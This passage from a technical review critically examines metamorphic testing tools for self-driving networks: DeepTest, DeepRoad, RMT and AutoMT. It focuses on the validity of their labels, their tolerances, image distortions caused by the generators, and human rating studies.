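Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the errors from simple alterations from 23,391 to 3, so the error count for these alterations reflects the tolerance more than the networks. The count also depends on ε. At λ = 5, it is 95 for ε = 0.01 and 641 for ε = 0.05. For fog, 31% of the failures remain after the same tenfold increase in λ, because the network's steering in those cases was too far from the label to fall within any reasonable tolerance.

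At λ = 1, many unaltered images would fail too, since any image with an above-average error breaks the rule. Counting how many source images fail the same rule would show how many failures the alterations added. Tian and colleagues instead report that the altered images that failed had a mean squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for their source images. On average, the networks had done well on the source images and badly on the altered ones, so most failures did result from the alterations. These figures don't show whether the network or the label was wrong.

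### Combined alterations and white images

The guided search started from 100 source images and looked for altered versions that activated new parts of a network. It produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If the 820 reported errors came from these images, the networks failed on 61% of them overall, and Rambo failed on 77% of its set. A failure rate that high is a reason to check the images before concluding that the networks are at fault.

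The published search script for Chauffeur can tilt the road by almost 60° while keeping the steering label that the driver produced on a level road. At each step, the script draws two alterations, applies each separately to the same starting image and keeps only the second result. Each successful image becomes the starting point for the next step, so alterations accumulate. One step can rotate the picture by up to 30° or shift it by up to 50 pixels, so two rotations in a row can produce the tilt of almost 60°.

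Contrast changes can also accumulate. Three successive increases by a factor of 1.9 multiply every pixel value by almost 7, and since the maximum is 255, everything except the darkest parts of the scene turns white. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reran DeepTest and another tool, DeepXplore, using their developers' code. They found that many of the resulting images were completely white but still had their original steering labels. They do not say how many, or which alterations were responsible. A white image is not a valid test, so an error reported on it is meaningless. A car that receives such an image should perhaps slow down or hand over to the driver, but none of the three networks could do either.

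### The 130 false alarms

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged that the steering was safe in 130 cases, about 2% of the total. The percentage is low largely because of Rambo's fog failures, and without them it is 4.6%. For the simple alterations it is 8% (27 out of 330), even though only these had gone through the filter. The paper does not break down the 27 by alteration, but one of its two examples is an image from Epoch's tests shifted by 50 pixels. If all 27 came from alterations that move or distort the picture, they would make up 26% of the 102 errors in that group.

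The Morning Paper's *DeepTest*, a 2018 summary on a blog about computer science research, reports that manual checking found two false positives. That is the number of example pictures, not the total, so readers who relied on the summary would have thought the old labels were almost perfect.

The researchers call the check subjective and approximate. All of them reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms, but they had built the tool, and they give no written criterion for safe steering. A still image is also weak evidence of safety, because it shows neither the car's speed nor what the network does next. Asking whether the output was safe also does not catch invalid tests. On a white image, an arbitrary steering angle would probably look unsafe, so a reviewer would confirm it as an error of the network. The researchers did not look for hidden faults among the images that passed, although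 a tolerance of 13.7° would make such faults likely. The figure of 130 is best read as a minimum.

### Retraining on rain and fog

Tian and colleagues also used altered images as training data. They added rain and fog to images from one recorded drive, retrained Epoch on the original training data plus a random 66% of the altered images, and tested it on the remaining 34%. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered images.

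DeepTest retrained Epoch on images with added rain and fog, which was the right choice because these effects leave the correct steering nearly unchanged. Retraining on sheared or rotated images with the old labels could have taught Epoch to ignore its position in the lane. The size of the improvement is less convincing, because neighbouring images in a video are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training data, with the same Photoshop effects. Testing on a different drive, in real rain, would show whether the improvement generalizes.

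### Neuron coverage and steering changes as guides

DeepTest uses a guided search to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image has activated. Tian and colleagues counted a neuron as activated when its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeded 0.2.

Neuron coverage resembles code coverage, the share of a program's code that software tests have run. For neuron coverage to be useful, images that activate new neurons should also reveal new behaviour. Tian and colleagues found rank correlations between coverage and steering angle of −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). All three are statistically significant, but with thousands of images even weak correlations easily reach significance. Only Epoch's is strong, and the other two are negative. These results weakly support their conclusion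 that coverage can guide testing in general.

Later studies of coverage were mostly negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2, by making small, deliberately misleading pixel changes while increasing coverage. For the steering networks, they divided the range of angles into 2° intervals and counted an output in the wrong interval as an error. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of errors found, two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. None was above 0.30 for the DAVE-2 networks. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. These pixel changes differ from DeepTest's rotations and filters, so the figures do not apply directly to DeepTest, but the white images came from DeepTest's own code.

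*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not help make networks more robust. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues re-examined a finding by Yan and co-authors that a search guided by coverage was less effective than one that used the network's gradients, meaning the calculated effect of each pixel on the output. The debate has since moved to newer, more elaborate coverage measures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review for the 2026 ICSE software engineering conference, examines one of the leading measures and reports that its score can depend on the order of the tests and that adding a test can lower the score.

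A tester could instead keep the images that change the steering most. *Fuzzing the brain*, a paper on testing networks that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system, also recommends choosing tests by their outputs. It favours tests whose outputs come close to the limits of safe operation or differ meaningfully from earlier outputs. With altered road images, however, the largest steering changes may come from the most badly damaged pictures, or from shifts after which the steering ought to change. Ranking images by steering change therefore works only after the tester has removed invalid images and corrected the labels.

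Even when the labels are correct, a low steering error on stored images does not show that a network will keep a car near the centre of its lane, though a high error is a reliable sign that it won't. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other networks from the same competition in 90 simulated scenarios, with labels that the simulator calculated from the road. They scored each network on the stored images and then let it steer the simulated car. When the average error on the images was at least 2.5°, the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane in all but two cases, both borderline and on short roads. But in 40 to 57 of the 90 scenarios, depending on the network, the car strayed that far even though the average error was below 2.5°. In one of these, the error was under 1° on every image, but the small errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres from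 the centre.

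## Generated snow and rain: DeepRoad

DeepRoad changes the weather in a road image without changing the viewpoint. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's images were unrealistic, so when a network failed on one, nobody could tell whether the network or the test was at fault. In the version presented at the ASE 2018 software engineering conference, they list the defects: shifted images had black margins, the fog did not vary with distance, and the rain was just lines drawn over the scene, although real rain usually wets the windscreen and blurs the view. They therefore dropped shifts, rotations and shears, and trained a generator to redraw images of sunny drives with heavy snow or hard rain. They did this for realism, but it also removed the alterations most likely to make the original steering wrong.

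### How UNIT redraws a scene

The generator is a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G produces images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Both are trained on the same quantity:

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

Here y is a real image of the desired kind, x is the image to translate, and E is the average over many images. Training adjusts D to increase this quantity and G to reduce it, until D can hardly separate generated images from real ones. The formula compares the two groups of images and has no term that compares G(x) with x.

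DeepRoad uses a translator called UNIT, which Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) describe in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. The ideal training data would be pairs of images showing the same view in sunshine and in snow. Such pairs are rare, so UNIT learns from two unrelated sets of images. It has two encoders (E₁ for sunny images and E₂ for snowy ones), two generators (G₁ and G₂) and two discriminators. Training combines four requirements:

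1. Each encoder compresses an image into a code, and the matching generator must rebuild the image from it, so G₁(E₁(x₁)) should be close to x₁.
2. Both kinds of weather share one hidden code, which ideally describes only the content of the scene, such as a car in front and trees behind. To encourage this, the encoders share the weights of their last layers and the generators those of their first layers.
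3. To translate a sunny image, UNIT encodes it with E₁ and decodes it with G₂. The snow discriminator must find the result hard to distinguish from real snow.
4. Translating the result back must restore the original, so G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x₁)))) should also be close to x₁. This is the cycle loss.

After training, the follow-up image for a sunny image i is τ(i) = G₂(E₁(i)).

The sunny images came from two Udacity highway recordings with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. For snow and rain, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from each of two YouTube videos: a 29-minute video of driving on snow in Greenville, North Carolina, and a 69-minute one titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR". They manually removed frames that showed windscreen wipers. DeepRoad's generator learned what snow looks like from a single video, whereas Liu and colleagues had used 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy images from different days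 and cities.

### Comparing two outputs of one network

DeepRoad counts the images on which a network's steering changes by more than an error bound ε:

Σ [ |f(i) − f(τ(i))| > ε ]

The bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all source images. This rule doesn't use a human steering label, as DeepTest's does. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 14°, DeepTest's rule passed a network that swung from 10° left to 10° right and failed one that steered 15° left on both images. DeepRoad's rule fails the first network and passes the second, because the second network's two outputs are the same, though both are wrong.

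Comparing two outputs isolates the effect of the alteration, and it works on any recorded video, even without steering data. But it doesn't show which output is wrong. If a network steers badly in sunshine and correctly in snow, DeepRoad reports a failure. A tester who has labels can avoid this by first removing the source images on which the network is already wrong.

### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested three networks from the Udacity competition. The first, Autumn, calculates optical flow (the apparent movement between consecutive images) and derives a steering angle from it. DeepTest had already tested the second, Chauffeur. The third, Rwightman, has no public design, but the test needs only its outputs.

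| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn accounts for 72% of the failures at 10° and 95% at 40°. Its failure count in rain is the same at every bound, so the generated rain changed its steering either by more than 40° or by no more than 10°. Gradually worsening visibility would normally produce a spread of differences, so it seems more likely that Autumn's output jumped to an extreme value.

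Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it uses no earlier images, but its optical flow input is calculated from consecutive images. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the texture of the snow or rain may flicker between frames, and the optical flow would register this flicker as movement. If that is what happened, the generator caused many of these failures, and DeepRoad has the same difficulty attributing failures that Zhang and colleagues criticised in DeepTest. Running Autumn on real footage of snow and rain would help settle the question.

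The paper does not say whether the bounds refer to the steering wheel or the front wheels. If they refer to the steering wheel, as the raw angles in the Udacity recordings do, a difference of 10° is only about 0.7° at the front wheels, which is within the range of ordinary error. In *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020) trained a camera network on driving from Finnish roads, about half of it in winter conditions. On test drives that included wet and snow-covered roads, the network's steering-wheel angle still differed from the driver's by 7.2° (root mean squared error). A difference of 40° is harder to dismiss, because it is about 2.7° at the front wheels. That would put a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase on a circle with a radius of 60 metres, which is far too sharp for a highway.

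### Whether the road stays in place

The invariance relation holds only if the generated image shows the same road as the source image. None of UNIT's four requirements directly compares the lane edges in the two images. If left and right bends are equally common in both training sets, a translator that mirrored every road would satisfy the discriminators. It would also satisfy the cycle loss, because mirroring an image twice restores it. The shared weights make such a translator unlikely, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weight-sharing alone does not guarantee matching images.

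The cycle loss is also weaker than it appears. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found that a related translator, trained on aerial photographs and maps, hid information about the source image in a nearly invisible pattern in its output. A road could therefore vanish from the visible picture and still return when the image is translated back, so a tester can't confirm that an image is sound by translating it back and checking that the original reappears. In *Sem-GAN*, Cherian and Sullivan (2018) also point out that a reversible translation may change what the objects in a scene are.

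Differences between the training sets can cause a translator to make such changes. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) studied translation from video-game images to photographs of real streets. The game images contained more sky and the photographs more vegetation, so translators turned some of the sky into vegetation to match the photographs. DeepRoad's training sets also came from different roads. If trees stood closer to the road in Greenville, or if snow covered the lane markings there, the discriminator could more easily reject a generated image that kept the open verges and clear markings of the Udacity highway.

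How often this moves the road is uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested UNIT on satellite photographs and maps, for which they had the correct translations. It got 60% of pixels right with both the shared weights and the cycle loss, and about 57% with either one alone. Pixel accuracy measures colour, so it does not show how many roads moved.

An experiment by Bewley, Rigley and colleagues at the British self-driving company Wayve, reported in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), is closer to DeepRoad's use. They added losses for steering and image content to a UNIT-type translator and used it to translate between simulated and real roads. In the examples they inspected, the translator generally preserved the road's curvature and the car's position. But when the simulated car had almost left the road, the translator produced a view more like those in the real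 recordings, where the car was rarely so far off course. The car in the source image needed a sharp steering correction, but the translated image no longer showed that need. On city streets, the translator sometimes turned a car into a footpath, and the safety driver then had to intervene.

Bewley and colleagues also trained a steering network on translated images with the simulator's original labels. On recorded real drives, its average error, weighted equally across steering ranges, was 0.045 on a scale where 1 is full steering. Always driving straight gave an error of 0.093. The old labels were therefore accurate enough on average for a network to learn from them. A tester needs more than average accuracy, because each reported failure depends on the label for one image. The images that cause the largest steering changes may also be the ones in which the translator moved the road.

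Zhang and colleagues judged from examples that DeepRoad's images kept the shapes of roads and trees. They also acknowledged that trees or cars may go missing, which could undermine the test. A missing tree is usually harmless, but if the car ahead disappears, the correct speed changes, and perhaps the correct steering does too.

### Whether a driver would steer differently on snow

Even a perfect translation of a road image into snow or rain may change the correct response. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reports in *Snow and Ice* that average speeds on main urban roads fall by 30 to 40% on snowy or slushy surfaces, and that heavy snow slows freeway traffic by 5 to 40%. FHWA also reports that speeds fall by 10 to 25% on wet main roads with traffic signals. A test that requires speed to stay the same would therefore mark careful driving as a failure, and later tools replaced it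 with rules under which the car should slow down.

DeepRoad tests only steering, for which the assumption is much safer. In the simple car model used for pure pursuit, the wheel angle for a bend depends on the bend's radius and the wheelbase, so slowing down does not change it. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) makes the same assumption about fog, on the grounds that people would expect the same steering angle in clear and foggy images. The assumption is reasonable for fog and rain as long as the driver can still see the road.

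Snow can also change where on the road a car should drive. A driving instructor quoted in SlashGear's *Where Should You Drive When Snow Hides The Road Lines?* says that other vehicles' tracks often give more grip, so following them may be safer than keeping the normal lane position. The television station Denver7 advises drivers to keep as far right as possible and not to assume that earlier drivers stayed in their lane. These recommendations can lead to different paths, and both can differ from the path in the sunny recording. By the earlier calculation, moving half a metre sideways takes an initial turn of roughly 6° at the steering wheel, so careful driving could account for some differences near the 10° bound but not for those above 40°. Any tracks in the image are also generated, so they may lead somewhere the original driver never went.

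If snow hides the lane markings, the original steering label may be correct but impossible to infer from the picture. Lane-keeping methods for snow use other cues. *Development of Robust Lane-Keeping Algorithm Using Snow Tire Track Recognition* estimates the lane centre from tyre tracks, and *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the posts beside rural roads. An image with no markings, tracks or posts is a poor test of steering, because a human driver could not reliably find the lane either. The Finnish recordings avoid this problem because each snowy image comes with the driver's actual steering on that snow.

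### Input validation

The conference version of DeepRoad adds input validation, a step meant to run in the car and reject images unlike those the driving network was trained on. It passes each image through VGGNet, an existing image-recognition network, to extract features that describe the image's content and texture. It then compresses these features to three numbers and measures the image's distance from each of 600 sampled training images. If the average distance to the nearest 100 exceeds a threshold, the system does not steer and can prompt the driver to take over.

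Zhang and colleagues tried this only on real images. With a threshold of 2.5, it rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. They chose this threshold as an illustration after plotting the distances for the same images, so the rates on new recordings could be worse.

This step checks neither realism nor the steering label. It rejects most images of real snow because the training images were sunny. It would reject most of DeepRoad's snow too, even if that snow were perfectly realistic, so it cannot filter the generated tests. It could also accept a sunny image in which a generator had bent the road, as long as the overall content and texture resembled the training data. Checking realism would require comparing generated snow with real snow, and checking the label would require comparing the road's position before and after the translation.

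### Later generators

*Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents TACTIC, a tool that replaces UNIT with a translator called MUNIT. MUNIT splits an image into a content code and a style code, so it can redraw one road in many kinds of snow or rain. TACTIC searches for the styles that cause the greatest number and variety of failures, but it still counts any steering change beyond a set tolerance as a failure. The search may therefore favour styles that damage the road in the picture as well as those that expose faults in the network. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) still uses GANs, while other recent tools edit scenes with diffusion models.

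## Traffic rules that say how driving should change: RMT and AutoMT

DeepTest and DeepRoad check that a network's steering stays the same, so neither can test whether a car slows down for a pedestrian. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) presented RMT (rule-based metamorphic testing), a tool that can. The tester writes a traffic rule in plain English, and RMT turns it into an expected-change relation. The results below come from the paper's revised version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2022. AutoMT, released in October 2025 by a team that includes two of the same researchers, uses language models to extract such relations from official traffic rules. A traffic rule usually gives only the direction of a change, so the tester still has to decide how much the car should slow down and in which scenes. The number of reported failures depends heavily on both decisions.

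### From a sentence to a verdict

According to one of RMT's rules, if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the car should slow down by at least 30%. The "if" part describes the alteration, and the "then" part the expected response.

For the "if" part, RMT analyses the grammar and compares each noun with a list of things that occur in traffic, such as lanes, signs, vehicles and weather. It accepts any match with a similarity above 0.75, so "person" matches "pedestrian", with a similarity of 0.89. The verb must correspond to adding, removing or replacing something, and "appears" is closest to adding. The result is an instruction to add a pedestrian on the roadside.

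In the "then" part, "slow down" becomes a decrease, "at least" a minimum, and "30%" its size. If the network outputs a speed of x₁ for the source image and x₂ for the follow-up image, it passes when

(x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 30%

If a rule has no percentage, the condition is x₁ > x₂. A rule that the output should stay the same becomes an invariance relation like DeepRoad's.

RMT has three engines for making the follow-up image:

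- To add an object, it cuts one out of another image in the dataset and pastes it in. It finds the outline with a label map, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. It then slides the cut-out sideways until the bottom left corner moves off the road.
- To remove or replace an object, it edits the label map, and a GAN called Pix2pixHD paints a new image from the result. Erasing lane lines means relabelling their pixels as road.
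- To change the weather or the time of day, it uses UNIT, the translator from DeepRoad.

A filter rejects a source image if something already stands where the new object should go, or if the object to be removed or replaced is very small. When the change is to weather or time of day, the filter rejects follow-up images that barely differ from the source, because the source was probably already rainy or dark.

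Suppose the network outputs 50 km/h for the original road. It passes if it outputs 35 km/h or less with the pedestrian in place. An output of 48 km/h fails, although it would pass the version of the rule without a percentage.

The pasting method can produce odd scenes. The label maps have a separate class for lane lines, so the cut-out could stop at a painted line in the middle of the road unless the software treats lines as road. For another rule, which brings the pedestrian closer to the car, Deng and colleagues describe moving the cut-out down the picture but not enlarging it. On a flat road, someone whose feet are twice as far below the horizon is half as far away and should look twice as tall. A cut-out moved that far without being enlarged would therefore depict a person half as tall as the original.

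### Most of the slowdowns were tiny

Deng and colleagues trained three network designs on A2D2, a dataset of drives in Germany, with separate versions for speed and steering. DeepTest had also tested one of these designs, Epoch. The other two, VGG16 and ResNet101, are image-recognition networks that the researchers adapted to output a single number. From 942 test images, RMT produced 3,846 pairs of source and follow-up images for seven rules. That total includes 532 pairs twice, because the two rules with a single pedestrian share them. The rules on speed limit signs and night driving, and the pedestrian rule without a percentage, come from driver handbooks. The researchers devised the other four.

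| Alteration | Expected response | Pairs | Epoch violations | VGG16 violations | ResNet101 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 532 | 55.3% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| Add a speed limit sign | Slow down | 425 | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 532 | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Add a pedestrian, then bring them closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
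| Erase the lane lines | Same steering | 476 | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees | Same steering | 604 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Turn day into night | Slow down | 942 | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

For VGG16 and the simple pedestrian rule, the paper gives a violation rate of 8.65% in one table and 86.47% in another. The reported count of 46 violations in 532 pairs matches 8.65%. A rate of 86.47% would require 460 violations, so somebody probably added a digit by mistake.

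VGG16 and ResNet101 seem to do well on the simple pedestrian rule, but they pass mainly because any slowdown counts, however small. Deng and colleagues repeated the tests with minimum slowdowns, and most of the passes disappeared:

| Alteration and network | Any slowdown | At least 10% | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, Epoch | 55.3% | 96.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Pedestrian, VGG16 | 8.7% | 88.7% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
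| Pedestrian, ResNet101 | 12.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| Night, Epoch | 93.1% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Night, VGG16 | 29.0% | 68.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Night, ResNet101 | 24.0% | 26.8% | 43.5% | 62.4% |

The percentages are again violation rates. ResNet101 slowed down for the pedestrian in 87% of the pairs, but by 10% or more in only 11%. The networks' mean speed error was 3.0 to 3.3, probably in km/h, so a 10% slowdown at 30 km/h is no larger than this error. ResNet101 responded much more strongly when the image was changed to night, which alters the whole picture.

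A slight slowdown is also weak evidence that the network recognised a pedestrian. In all three networks, the violation rates for the sign and the pedestrian are within about two percentage points of each other, so the networks may be responding to any pasted object. Pasting a bush or a litter bin in the same place would test this. Epoch's violation rate of 55% is close to the 50% expected from a network whose speed goes up or down at random after each edit.

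Deng and colleagues recognised that a network might slow down for some reason other than the pedestrian, so they added the rule with the approaching pedestrian. Violations rose for all three networks, but part of the increase is automatic because the network now has to meet two conditions. Three unrelated speeds fall in the required order only one time in six, so random outputs would break the rule in 83% of cases. *SMET* (2021), which describes another tool for testing driving models, also found complex scenes more effective than simple ones at revealing potential defects, though a higher failure rate there could also partly reflect the number of conditions.

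The 30% requirement has a different problem. It makes sense if the network outputs a speed to aim for, but these networks learned from the driver's actual speed in each frame. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² needs 1.4 seconds to slow from 50 to 35 km/h, so the recorded speed is still 50 km/h in the frame where the pedestrian first appears.

### Steering that barely changes

For the two steering rules, Deng and colleagues set a tolerance of 1.39° at the front wheels. They got this by scaling DeepRoad's 10° bound from a range of ±180° at the steering wheel to ±25° at the front wheels. But they used a ratio of 14.4 to 1 for the steering labels, and the same ratio would have given a tolerance of only 0.7°.

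The networks' mean steering errors were 2.65° to 2.73°, about twice the tolerance of 1.39°. A network can still pass, because the test, like DeepRoad's, compares only the network's own two outputs. But a 1.5° change in VGG16's steering, which exceeds the tolerance, may well bring it closer to the correct angle. The tolerance is also not especially strict, since a 1.39° error puts a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase about a metre off its line after 15 metres.

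Epoch and ResNet101 had almost no steering violations, and Deng and colleagues concluded that they perform well on these rules. But they may have passed because their steering hardly depends on the picture. With a tolerance of zero, erasing the lane lines produced no violations in Epoch and one in ResNet101, out of 476 pairs. Pix2pixHD repaints the whole picture, so a network that responds to the image at all should almost always change its output by a small fraction of a degree. Even if the test rounded the outputs, they barely changed.

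Rain also had little effect on ResNet101 and Epoch. When Deng and colleagues compared RMT's rain with their reproductions of DeepTest's and DeepRoad's, ResNet101 broke the steering rule on at most 2 of 942 images and Epoch on at most 20, while VGG16 broke it on 501 to 546. VGG16 was the only network whose steering responded much to the pictures. It had the most violations but also a slightly lower mean error than the others.

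A network that always steers straight might have a similar mean error on this test set. Calculating that error from the steering labels would take a few seconds and would show whether these networks had learned to steer.

### Why tests need both kinds of relation

A network with a constant output passes every invariance relation and fails every expected-change relation that requires a real change. If the network outputs the same value c for every image, then

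|c − c| = 0 ≤ ε and (c − c) / c = 0 < 30%

The first statement holds for every alteration and every tolerance, so adding more kinds of rain or fog will never expose the fault. Any relation that requires the car to slow down will expose it, but a weaker one, such as "the car should not speed up", will not, because a constant speed satisfies it.

The opposite fault is a network that slows sharply whenever anything in the picture changes. It passes every rule that only requires a slowdown. An invariance relation can catch it, for example one that repaints a parked car and requires the same speed. An upper limit on the slowdown would also help. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which presents a simulator-based tool called CoCoMEGA, lists some rules that set both a minimum and a maximum, but its experiments only required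 a slowdown of at least 20%.

RMT can express both kinds of relation, but its seven rules use expected-change relations only for speed and invariance relations only for steering. A speed network that slows for any pasted object would therefore pass, and so would a steering network that ignores the road. Mirrored images or the shifted views from ALVINN would provide expected-change relations for steering.

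In a simulator, a car with constant steering soon leaves the road, so a lack of violations is easier to interpret. CoCoMEGA tested a driving system called Interfuser in a simulator and found no weather change that made it violate the steering rule, which had a tolerance of 1°. Interfuser had to drive the route to produce that result, so it cannot have ignored the road.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the same two faults in image recognition networks, which are too insensitive to changes that matter and too sensitive to changes that don't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against oversensitivity made networks worse at detecting small changes that alter the correct answer. Retraining a driving network only on its invariance failures carries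 a similar risk, because the network can reduce those failures by becoming less sensitive to the road.

Testers of language models also use both kinds of relation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) separates invariance tests from "directional expectation" tests, and *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) does the same.

### When a rule applies

One of RMT's rules expects the steering to stay the same when the lane lines disappear. The driver's original steering is still safe because the road has not moved, but human drivers use lane lines to position the car. The rule penalises a network for doing the same and passes one that ignores the lines. A more useful test would move the lines sideways and expect the steering to follow, as a driver would at roadworks. The tester should also use Pix2pixHD to repaint each image from its unaltered label map and check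 the steering on the repainted image. Otherwise, a violation may come from the repainting instead of from the missing lines or the new trees.

The rule for speed limit signs needs a condition, because a car already moving at walking pace has no reason to slow down for one. If the sign shows a limit of v, a better relation would be

if x₁ > v, then x₂ ≤ v

For slower cars, the sign should leave the speed roughly unchanged, which is an invariance relation. The correct relation for the same sign therefore depends on the car's speed. RMT's filter checks the picture for free space but does not check the car's speed, even though A2D2 includes it.

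In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) define a relation as an implication, meaning that if the two inputs are related in the stated way, the outputs must be too. Their earlier definition, for CoCoMEGA, joined the two parts with "and". Taken literally, that means any pair of scenes the rule doesn't apply to breaks the relation, whereas under the implication such a pair cannot break it.

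The condition can also change during a drive. The car doesn't have to brake as soon as a pedestrian comes into view far ahead, so CoCoMEGA checks the speed only during a "critical interval", when the pedestrian is close enough to require a slowdown. For a rule about weather, the interval is the whole drive. The simulator supplies the exact distances, which a tester with a single photograph would have to estimate.

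MetaTrimmer, a general software-testing tool, uses test results to find the conditions under which a relation applies. According to *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023), it runs a program on generated inputs, applies a relation to each and logs the violations and passes. A person then inspects both groups to find the inputs for which the relation holds, as described in *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023). This resembles DeepTest's filter and has a similar weakness. If a network never slows down for pedestrians at night, the rule would appear from the log alone to apply only by day. The inspector has to know enough about driving to recognise that the network is at fault.

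### What drivers thought of RMT's failures

The 2020 preprint reports that six judges confirmed the detected violations. For the later version, Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded those with less than a year of driving experience. The raters saw a sample of 345 image pairs with VGG16's outputs. They scored how realistic each altered image was and how reasonable the network's new output was, both from 1 to 7. Each batch of 23 pairs took about 15 minutes and paid 50 cents.

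Raters found the pasted pedestrians and signs realistic, giving them mean scores of about 6. Night scenes and images with lane lines removed averaged above 5, and images with buildings turned into trees averaged about 4.7.

The reasonableness scores are more of a problem. If the rules were right, raters should have given low scores to the outputs that RMT flagged as violations. But for most rules, the median score for flagged outputs was 6, so raters found them reasonable. Only the rules on trees and night driving had lower scores, averaging about 4 and 5. Across the whole sample, flagged outputs had a higher mean score than unflagged ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that the violations are probably real errors, but these scores point towards false alarms.

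The sample contained few violations, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they should have balanced it. For the two rules with a single pedestrian, RMT had flagged only 5.36% of the sampled pairs, which fits 3 out of 56. They must have classified these pairs by the simple rule, because VGG16 breaks the 30% rule in 95.7% of cases. In the pedestrian pairs that RMT had not flagged, VGG16 had usually slowed by less than 10%, and the raters' median score was again 6. Most failures under the 30% rule are therefore probably false alarms by the drivers' standards.

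The raters also often disagreed with each other. Deng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha averaged 0.48 for realism and 0.37 for reasonableness. Researchers who use this measure commonly want at least 0.67, though Deng and colleagues call the ratings fairly consistent.

Experts found CoCoMEGA's violations more convincing. Three safety engineers rated its 50 most severe cases, and their average agreement that a case involved a safety risk was between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. But they saw only these cases, with the violations marked, so their ratings do not show how many milder violations were false alarms.

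### AutoMT: relations extracted by language models

AutoMT tries to match each rule to a suitable scene before altering anything. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Three language models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each turn a rule into a relation with three parts: a type of road, an alteration and an expected response. For example, if AutoMT adds a red light to a scene where a car is approaching an intersection, the car should slow down. ChatGPT-4o then checks the candidates with yes-or-no questions, and AutoMT keeps the most consistent one.

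Three experts in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations matched the traffic rules. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of judgements for Germany and 94.4% for California. One AutoMT relation required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, but an expert pointed out that the car might already be driving below that speed, which was also an objection to RMT's sign rule. Another relation required the car to keep its current speed at a green light, which would leave a stationary car standing there.

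To avoid such mismatches, AutoMT uses a vision-language model to describe the time of day, weather, road and nearby objects in the source images. It adds the recorded speed and steering to this description, and a language model picks the relation that fits best. Liang and colleagues say this restricts the sign rule to cars above the speed limit and the green-light rule to moving cars, but they do not report how often the selection gets the speed condition right.

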